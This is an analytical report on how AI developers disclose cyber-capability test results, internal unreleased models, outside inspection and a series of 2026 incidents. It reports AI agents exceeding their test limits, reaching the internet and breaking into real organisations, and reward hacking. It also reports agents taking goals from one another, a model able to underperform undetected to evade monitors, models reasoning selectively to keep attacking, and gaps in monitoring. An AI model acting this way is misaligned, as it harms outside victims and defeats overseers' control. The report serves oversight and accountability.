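| | Claude Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2026 | September 3, 2026, the day of release |
| Cyber tests named | CVE Rediscovery, ExploitBench, ExploitGym, CyScenarioBench, Binary Exploitation Benchmark | ExploitBench and an internal update of it, ExploitGym, SEC-bench Pro, SRE-Bench, Sandbox Bench |
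| Scores | CVE Rediscovery 89.6%; ExploitGym 341 of 869 tasks; ExploitBench near the maximum | ExploitBench 100%; ExploitGym 42.4% |
| Safeguards | Lighter than those on the public version, Fable 5.2; off for the comparison model, Opus 5.5 | Production safeguards off |
| Outside testers named | AISI, METR, Frontier Design | Irregular |
| Company's verdict | Below Anthropic's second cyber tier | "Critical", OpenAI's top level |

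The verdicts appear to differ more than the scores. OpenAI rates a model critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws unaided, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal. To reach Anthropic's second tier, a model must be able to run whole operations autonomously, develop new offensive methods and adapt to keep its foothold. Two equally capable models could therefore get different verdicts. Mowshowitz asks which results would have led Anthropic to a different verdict, and the question applies to any threshold that a company defines only in words. Unless the company states before testing which result would decide the verdict, outsiders can't tell whether the verdict followed from the test results.

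The row on safeguards shows whose access a score describes. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, but Fable blocks requests for exploits and passes them to the older Opus 4.8. Only approved organisations get broad access to Mythos. A test with safeguards off shows what an approved user, or a thief who stole the weights, could do with the model. A test with safeguards on shows what an ordinary customer could do, provided the testers tried hard to bypass the safeguards. For the earlier Fable 5, Business Standard's *Claude Fable 5 explained* reports that active safeguards almost completely suppressed successful attacks. Anthropic wrote in that model's card that breaking its cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

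Claims about safeguards are harder to check than claims about capability. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1, but Anthropic considers the newer version's safeguards just as robust. Both statements can be true if most of the requests that only Fable 5.1 blocked were harmless. To confirm this, readers would need to know what share of harmful requests each version lets through.

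METR's published findings on Mythos 5.2 concern the model's ability to automate AI research, so METR's name in the card is not evidence that it checked the hacking scores. OpenAI's later card for GPT-6.2 Astra is more informative because it includes two differing outside cyber assessments. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, AISI placed the model at the frontier of cyber capability, while Irregular's results showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra had already averaged 100% on several of Irregular's sets of challenges, so there may have been little room for improvement.

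Most of the evidence on how other developers report is older. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 AI agents and found that only four had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The rest had at most a card for the underlying model, which is a poor guide to cyber risk because much of that risk depends on the agent's tools. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight of the index's safety fields. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, and Manus each had information in one. Outside tests are a more useful source for newer Chinese models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

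### How to check a cyber score

Elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance, differs between tests and can change what a score means. OpenAI describes it in unusual detail for ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description of the bug, the patch that fixed it, and tools for running and debugging the engine. It must turn the flaw into an attack. The test therefore measures exploitation, not discovery, and it runs the engine without the rest of the browser's defences.

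The model gets five attempts at each flaw. Graders look for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker likes, known as arbitrary code execution. If f is the number of different signs seen across the five attempts, the score for one flaw is

s = 1 if any attempt achieves arbitrary code execution; otherwise s = f/16

and the benchmark score is the average of s over the 41 flaws. A model that succeeded only once in five attempts on every flaw would score 100%, with 41 successes in 205 attempts. Astra is probably far more reliable than that, since it scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, but the headline figure can't establish it. An attacker who can retry at little cost may need only one success. A defender who wants to know how much noise the attack makes along the way also needs the failures.

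OpenAI warns that Astra's perfect score may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different V8 flaw from 2024, and exploited that instead. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed this kind of overlap between training data and tests. To avoid the overlap, OpenAI built a second set of tasks from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. This result is stronger evidence of skill than the perfect score, because Astra can't have memorised the answers to the second set.

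Scores are hard to compare over time when the tests or grading methods change. OpenAI slightly changed how it scores ExploitBench after the Sol card, which raised results a little. It also replaced the grading method for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in JavaScript engines, and retired its internal capture-the-flag exercises because models had mastered them. These changes are reasonable, but a reader comparing the new card with the old one may mistake a change in scoring for an improvement in the model. Developers can address this by rerunning the older model under the new rules, as OpenAI did with Sol, which scored 78.5% on ExploitBench.

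Comparisons between companies are harder still. On ExploitGym, Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of 869 tasks (39.2%) and Astra scored 42.4%, but this gap is too weak a basis for ranking the two models. If we treat the tasks as independent, each score has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so chance alone could plausibly produce the gap. The companies may also have allowed different budgets, tools or numbers of attempts. Some of the tasks are impossible, so both percentages understate the share of solvable tasks that each model completed.

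How developers present a result also affects how large it looks. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test asks a model to find 1,829 flaws that others have already published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. A developer could correctly describe this as a gain of 8.3 percentage points, a relative increase of 10%, or a 44% cut in missed flaws. None of these figures includes the number of false reports the model produced, which largely determines how useful it is to a maintainer with limited time.

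Customer testimony is easier to follow up when the customer is named. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's vulnerability discovery metrics in scans of the Firefox browser. Mozilla can confirm what it counted and knows which reports led to fixes. Anthropic also cites an unnamed security firm, which reported that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tested. Outsiders can't ask that firm how many bugs there were or which models it tested.

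A model may also fail a test on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could deliberately underperform without detection. This weakens any reassurance from a low score, though it doesn't mean Astra underperformed in its cyber tests, where it scored very highly. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being tested, and did so more often than other recent Claude models. A card that uses a poor result to argue for safety therefore needs evidence that the model was trying to do well.

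Most of the details a reader needs to check a cyber claim are simple, and few would help an attacker much.

| Detail | What it lets a reader check | Risk in publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks and when their flaws became public | Whether chance or memory explains the score | Very low |
| Attempts, time and token budget | Whether success is reliable and affordable | Low |
| Tools, hints and human help | How much of the work the model did | Low, unless the tools are themselves dangerous |
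| State of the safeguards | Which users could get the same performance | Very low |
| Result that would cross the threshold | Whether the verdict follows from the test | Low, though a company could tune its tests to stay below it |
| Each outside tester's subject and access | Whether the tester examined cyber capability | Very low |
| Full transcripts and working exploits | Whether the grading was correct | High while the flaws remain unpatched |

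### Reporting standards for dangerous-capability tests

A common reporting standard would make omissions easier to see. The best developed is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Companies that follow it explain what a test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. Its first version covers only chemical and biological tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed and colleagues, 2025) uses STREAM as a checklist to compare the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

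No equivalent standard for cyber tests seems to exist yet. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) covers the earlier steps of identifying cyber threats and setting thresholds, rather than how companies should report results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) offers a general template that a cyber tester could adopt. Its questions cover whether a comparison between models used the same datasets, prompts, scoring and access conditions, and how uncertainty about elicitation could affect the ranking. Answering them for the ExploitGym comparison would reveal its weakness.

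Much of STREAM would apply to hacking tests, but a cyber version would need additions. For a simulated break-in, the report should state whether anyone was defending the network, how many alarms the model set off and whether the designers had planted a way in. It should also state when each flaw became public and whether a patch existed.

Open-weight models need a different kind of model card, because users can alter the model after release. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card that records how the developer trained the model to behave safely, which tools the model had in testing, and its known failures. The card describes the model only as it was at release. A developer could also report how the model performs on cyber tasks after someone removes its safety training.

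### The case for holding detail back

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. Full transcripts and working exploits can help attackers and competitors. Publishing the tasks can also make the test unreliable. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a 2024 online essay, points out that the solutions may end up in the training data of future models, which would make those models appear more capable than they are. Astra's recall of an old V8 flaw shows how easily this can happen.

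These arguments justify withholding some material from the public, but not from everyone. The essay recommends that companies share sensitive tests privately with governments, outside evaluators and other developers, and perhaps publish a small, partly random sample with transcripts. Random choice would prevent a company from showing only its most flattering cases. If a company had misdescribed one result in ten, twenty transcripts drawn at random would include at least one misdescribed result about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). An outsider should make the draw, since a company could otherwise repeat it until it liked the sample.

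*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes fuller private access that could include complete internal test reports, transcripts of attempts to misuse the model, and results on how well the safeguards work. An evaluator could use these to catch incorrect methods or misleading results. Companies could restrict who sees the riskiest reports and redact sensitive passages that the conclusions don't depend on.

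Private sharing works only if the recipient has the time and freedom to use what it receives. Reed and colleagues note that several developers already give details to government AI safety institutes, but that testing before release sometimes happens under severe time pressure. They argue that a wider pool of reviewers would find more problems in a field still working out its methods. An auditor who finds a serious fault must also be able to tell the public. None of the 12 companies' frameworks guarantees that, so instead of trusting the developer, the public has to trust an auditor whom the developer can silence.

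The strongest argument for secrecy applies to only a small part of the information readers lack. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a score is the best of five attempts, or that METR examined research skills rather than hacking. Some of the dangerous material also becomes safer to publish over time. Once the maintainers have fixed the two previously unknown flaws that Astra used and users have installed the patches, OpenAI could publish the transcripts at much lower risk, and outsiders could see how much of the work the model did on its own.

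## What is known about models that have not been released

Companies usually publish a system card when they release a model, and by then their own staff may have used the model for weeks. Even before release, a model can attack outside systems from a company's test environment, as several did in 2026, and a thief who copies the weights gets the model without the safeguards that customers face. Outsiders without access can't test an unreleased model, but Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough about a few of them to show roughly how far the public record lags behind.

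### Mythos Preview's six weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of its alignment, meaning whether it behaved as its developers intended. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for the model on April 7, 42 days later. Instead of putting the model on general sale, the company gave access to the partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using the model in cyber defence. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* explains that general sale would have let anyone with a credit card obtain exploits for unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic's safety framework did not require the restriction.

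The general public got a model of this class on June 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5. That was 63 days after the system card and 105 days after the first internal use. In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists the wait among the company's costly safety decisions and estimates that it used up much of a several-month lead. Amodei has an interest in saying so, but the dates show that Anthropic held back a product it could have sold.

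Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulated attack on AISI's "The Last Ones" network. In March, anyone who judged the state of the art by the models on sale would have concluded that AI could not yet do this. AISI may have tested a later version than the one Anthropic's staff first used, so the gap between Mythos Preview and the models on sale could have been smaller in early March than this result suggests.

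Anthropic's own risk reporting lagged too. On February 24 the company also updated its safety framework, and it now promises that its risk reports will cover internal models it judges to pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones. But according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, the argument in the February risk report's section on automated research covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic may not have judged Mythos Preview to be riskier on its first day of use. Even so, people who read the report that spring were learning about a model that was no longer the strongest in use inside the company.

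### Astra and other models without a start date

OpenAI published its warning about Astra on August 7, one day after it reached its conclusion. That interval is not comparable with Anthropic's 42 days, which are counted from the first internal use, because OpenAI's one day is counted from a test result. OpenAI's August and September announcements don't give the date its staff started using Astra.

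The first announcement did describe changes to internal use: OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor all use of the model as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed that earlier monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments of the most advanced models and their main training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. Outsiders therefore learned of this gap after OpenAI had begun to close it.

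Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. Staff are then supposed to stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even if OpenAI meets both targets, a model could continue for about an hour after the system first detects suspicious activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

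By September 1 OpenAI was confident enough to call Astra critical. Some of the evidence came from experts who tested it against a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI reports that Astra built one attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a web file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. The company released the model on September 3, 27 days after its first warning, but initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers.

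Much less is known about other unreleased models. On August 14 Anthropic published a risk report that described an internal "Model 2", slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that Anthropic had no plans to release it. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models only for internal use. If so, it has probably trained others that it has never described.

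OpenAI also has an unreleased model of this kind, which it has never publicly named. The model played a key role in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI has since deactivated it. The public might never have heard of the model without the break-in.

| Model | Earliest known internal use in 2026 | Developer's public account | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
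| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24 | April 7 | 42 days |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | By July 15, the date the risk report describes | August 14 | At least 30 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | A few days before August 7 | August 7 | At least a few days |
| OpenAI's unnamed model | Before the Hugging Face break-in | After the break-in | Unknown |

Only the first delay has both a start and an end, so an average would mean little. The table also includes only models that the companies eventually acknowledged, so it omits the models with the longest delays, which would be any that a company trained, used and retired without disclosing them.

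### How far ahead the unreleased models are

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models that many of their employees considered too dangerous to release. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* says the story drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. These models are reportedly far more capable than the public ones. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, researchers have found no reliable way to control the models' behaviour in internal tests. Some employees want the companies to stop training new models.

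In their replies, the companies did not dispute that the stronger models exist, though anonymous employees may exaggerate or know only part of what their company is doing. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that it might hold back releases at a commercial cost. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

Outsiders can also check some of the evidence about unreleased models. An unreleased version of Claude helped a mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove results on hundreds of other problems. Mathematicians can verify a proof without access to the model that wrote it. Hacking produces no similarly harmless output for outsiders to check, and neither account of the Axios story gives a cyber score for these models.

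METR has studied how much unreleased models change estimates of AI progress. In November it published a study, based on deep access to Anthropic, of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises the results. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research on AI, though with less confidence.

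The scores of the internal models rule out the possibility that progress kept its old pace apart from a single jump with Mythos. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could still argue for that. Leaving out unreleased models can therefore distort estimates of the trend as well as of the current level. METR's study concerns general capability, so it doesn't establish that progress in hacking sped up by the same factor.

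### What developers could disclose

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for closing the gap. It covers any model that a developer uses for privileged work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. Such a model may have far more freedom inside the company than customers give it. The paper sorts the information to be disclosed into four categories and answers the main objections to disclosing each.

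| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Objections | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; benchmark scores; share of internal computing they use; big jumps in areas such as cyber-offence | Reveals strategy and coming models; may push rivals to race; tests are costly | Tell auditors first and the public after a short delay; publish summaries; rerun tests only at major updates or every 90 days |
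| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human steering; share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | Exposes proprietary methods; high autonomy may attract criticism | Publish an outline and give trusted third parties the details |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other controls; how the company tried to defeat them; results of misalignment tests | Helps attackers or misaligned models to evade the controls; may expose weak practices | Redact specifics; share them through secure channels |
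| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; how staff report and handle incidents | May expose weak practices; discourages companies from looking for faults; lets them excuse themselves by pointing to laxer rivals | Publish summaries; allow confidential reviews |

The remedies deal well with concerns about trade secrets and security, because a company can state that its internal model is much better at hacking than its public one without revealing any security flaw or training method. Companies have already published comparable facts piecemeal. Anthropic, for instance, reported that staff using Mythos Preview estimated an average fourfold gain in productivity.

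Embarrassment is harder to prevent. Charnock and colleagues concede that reporting confidentially may spare a company bad publicity but can't stop a regulator from finding its practices inadequate. They think the company still benefits, because it can fix the weakness before it causes an accident. The public benefits less from confidential reporting, since companies are most likely to keep confidential the findings that reflect worst on them.

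Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies unwilling to disclose everything prioritise four things: how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones, which safety measures are in place, which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, and how much of the training process human experts review. The first would help most with cyber risk. If an AI developer had disclosed a large jump in offensive skill in March 2026, even in one sentence, software companies would have known to speed up their patching.

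Such a disclosure is useful only if it arrives in time. Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days or whenever internal use changes significantly, whichever comes first. If a company reported only on the fixed schedule, a model that entered internal use at a random point in the cycle would wait 45 days on average for the next report, slightly longer than the 42 days Mythos Preview waited without any such rule. The chance of a report within 42 days would be 47% (42/90). Faster disclosure would therefore depend on the trigger for significant changes, which relies on the developer to notice and admit that something significant has happened.

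Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify a company's report without access to its models and the systems around them. They consider the incentive to mislead weak because a written statement could later be held against the company, but that risk deters a company only if someone can eventually find out the truth.

### What inspectors have found

METR has carried out much of the published inspection done inside AI companies. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, its first exercise across several companies, examined the risk of "rogue deployments", in which AI agents operate without their company's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The report appeared on May 19, 64 days after the end of the period it assessed. The companies redacted some passages, but METR stated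 that, except where it noted otherwise, none of these was important to its conclusions.

Inspectors can also attack a developer's systems and find vulnerabilities that no reader of a system card could find. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues.

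METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have also differed from what the company published. In May, METR judged that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR drew partly on non-public material and expected Anthropic to revise the report in line with its updated review.

METR reached a similar verdict on the August report in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models' misalignment was low as of July, but based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. An assessment that relies mainly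 on models' limited capabilities becomes less reassuring as models get stronger. The review came out on October 20, 97 days after the date the risk report described.

The examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Whatever the reason for them, these redactions made Anthropic look better than it was. METR said that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk had also been redacted from the November study, and Mowshowitz notes that the missing parts included the analysis of what might slow AI research down. In May, METR had been able to say that almost nothing important was missing.

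All of this work concerns misalignment and the automation of research. It can show whether a company would notice an agent attacking someone, but it cannot replace tests of how well the unreleased models can hack.

### The terms for embedded inspectors

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun working inside the company. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

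| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Office space, company laptops and tools broadly comparable to those of internal risk teams | An agreed scope for each organisation |
| Approval to publish | Not required; Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture | Confidential information |
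| Delays | Anthropic can only require redactions | OpenAI can request a delay |

Anthropic's terms give the inspectors more freedom. A company could more easily label an unwelcome test result "confidential information" than "customer data", because the first category is broader. METR can also say publicly that it disagrees with one of Anthropic's redactions, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

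OpenAI's arrangement involves more organisations, so one may catch a fault that another overlooks. They may still all miss the same things if none has a broad enough scope. A delay may matter little for a study of general practices, but it could make a warning about a new hacking skill worthless.

Some of Anthropic's evaluators have less freedom than METR. The company sorts evaluators into three levels, and those at the lowest, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. METR itself must accept binding agreements. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. Anthropic withholds details of model architecture by default because evaluators may also work for competitors, though it says it will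 generally try to share them when the stakes justify it.

Security professionals disagreed about how much the arrangement would achieve. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed it in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* and hoped it would become standard. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs replied that large banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of examined practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and suggested judging the arrangement by whether Anthropic adds inspectors as its models improve.

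Krell is right about coverage, but six people with good access can still show that a particular safeguard fails, as Rein did alone in three weeks. They are much less able to show that nothing important is wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI also chose their inspectors and wrote terms they could presumably decline to renew.

### The June 2026 order and the price of openness

The US order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 is less closely connected to disclosure than it first appears, although it looks like punishment for the company's openness.

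Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, together with Mythos 5, a version for selected partners that had fewer safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, it received an export control directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

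The government cited national security but gave no specific concern in its letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in making them look weak. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the source as a report by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

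Anthropic reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight other models it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If that is correct, the order did little to limit access to this capability. An American order also could not have recalled the copies of Kimi K2.7 that people had already downloaded.

The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored general access the next day, 19 days after the order. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised designated government partners earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, and advance copies of its misuse reports, but the episode did not oblige it to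 tell the public more.

The order may have penalised disclosure, but that is an inference. Anthropic had spent months publicising what Mythos-class models could do, and had said at launch that probably no developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Officials who took both statements seriously might have treated even a minor bypass as an emergency, and might have paid less attention to a company that had said less.

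But the known trigger for the order was a report by outside researchers, not anything Anthropic had published. The order may also have had a political motive, since the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026). And the order did not stop OpenAI from making a more alarming disclosure eight weeks later. OpenAI itself warned the press about Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and released the model within a month.

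The order may have a stronger effect on people who find jailbreaks. Researchers now know that a report about one model can interrupt service for all its users, and a developer may become more reluctant to let rivals or business partners probe its safeguards. This too is inference, and there is some evidence against it. Anthropic first responded by setting up a new programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks.

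The unpredictability of the penalty for disclosure may matter more than its size. Investors and executives told Axios that they wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions about access (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). A published rule would let a company work out the penalty in advance, while uncertainty gives its lawyers reason to advise saying as little as possible. However, companies might game fixed benchmarks, as the AI entrepreneur Siméon Campos warned in the same article.

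Planned stock market listings put conflicting pressures on companies. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how the two companies must persuade investors that their businesses are growing fast while assuring governments that their models are not unacceptably risky.

So far, the best-documented burdens on developers have come from acting on a dangerous finding rather than publishing it. OpenAI halted some training for two weeks, delayed its largest run until August 28 and paid for much more monitoring. It would have faced these delays and expenses even if it had told nobody. Such burdens give a company a reason to test less thoroughly, and a rule that only requires it to publish its results would not remove that reason.

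## How the break-ins during AI tests in 2026 became public

In 2026, models in several hacking tests got onto the open internet and attacked real organisations. Some of these incidents went unnoticed for months, even though testers normally have full transcripts. Companies confirmed others only after journalists had found them.

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the victim was told | When the public was told | Published | Withheld |
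|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face | It already knew; OpenAI came forward on July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | Reports by both companies and an outside review | Name of another affected service |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April or later | Anthropic, by July 24 | July 27 (two of three reached) | July 30 | Two reports, one transcript | Victims' names, other transcripts |
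| AISI | July 25–28 | AISI, July 28 | GitHub before publication; others undated | August 4 | Technical report | Targets' names, in the summary |
| Meta | Not stated | Irregular told Meta | Not stated | August 5, after a press report | Short statement | Victim's name, date, details |
| Kimi K3 | Not stated | Frontier Security, the tester | No victim | By August 7 | Tester's post | No immediate comment from the developer |
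| OpenAI and a German wiki | From May | Apparently OpenAI | Not stated | Early September, by outside researchers | Researchers' report, short OpenAI statement | When OpenAI learned of it |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Anthropic, in August | By September 9 | September 9 | Short summary | Victims' names, transcript |
| Google | May | Not stated; Irregular told developers in late July | Not stated | September 18, after a press report | Short statement | Victims' names, technical account |

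### How two companies found they had the same case

Hugging Face detected an intruder in its production systems in mid-July and removed it. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole attack to autonomous AI agents but could not identify the model behind them. The company thought the model might be a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one without safeguards. The disclosure did not mention the possibility that a developer was running a test.

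OpenAI hadn't made the connection either. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. Two days later an alert led its security staff to suspicious activity in its research network. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had found an OpenAI hostname in its own investigation.

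OpenAI announced its role the next day. It probably could not have stayed silent for long, because Hugging Face already had the hostname. The announcement (OpenAI, 2026) described one of the models as "pre-release", but a week later the company clarified that this was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It also disclosed that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the incident, and a few more during other evaluations. Hugging Face published its own 23-page report, which Fortune (2026) covered on July 29.

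OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report, published on August 26, added the most important information. They revealed that OpenAI had seen warning signs eight weeks before its first announcement. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, an alert led responders to a hacking evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared service. They fixed the problems they had found, and evaluations resumed on July 7. A day later the agents were back on the internet, and they later ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

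The people who led the July response didn't know how significant the messages between agents were. OpenAI had much of the evidence it needed, but the people who could have acted on it didn't have it. If an outsider had asked the company in June whether its models had ever escaped a test, it might have given an honest but wrong answer.

OpenAI's main explanation for the agents' behaviour is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The agents were looking for answers to ExploitGym, the test they were taking, but the break-in did not improve their scores. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. OpenAI also found that agents took on goals from other agents, and that some training had reinforced this kind of behaviour.

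OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the reasoning that models write as they work, but it did not use them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate investigation of the models' behaviour the same day, so readers do not have to rely on OpenAI's account alone.

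### Anthropic searched, then changed its explanation

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on July 23, and the company found three incidents within a day. All three happened in test environments from Irregular, the security firm that later assessed Astra. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

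Six runs, or about one in 23,500, had attacked outsiders. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems ran, and then got into a security company's infrastructure. In the sixth, an internal research model entered an unrelated company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, so without the search these incidents might never have been discovered.

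Anthropic's search also missed one break-in. The AI agent it used to find relevant transcripts had overlooked some runs with internet access. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review, the company discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to examine. The wider search found no other cases of similar or greater severity, although milder ones may exist.

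In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe the real systems were part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on September 9. Anthropic now attributes the attacks to two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively to justify continuing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

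The new explanation rests partly on an experiment in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and added clearer signs that its surroundings were real. The model wrote more often that it might cause real harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

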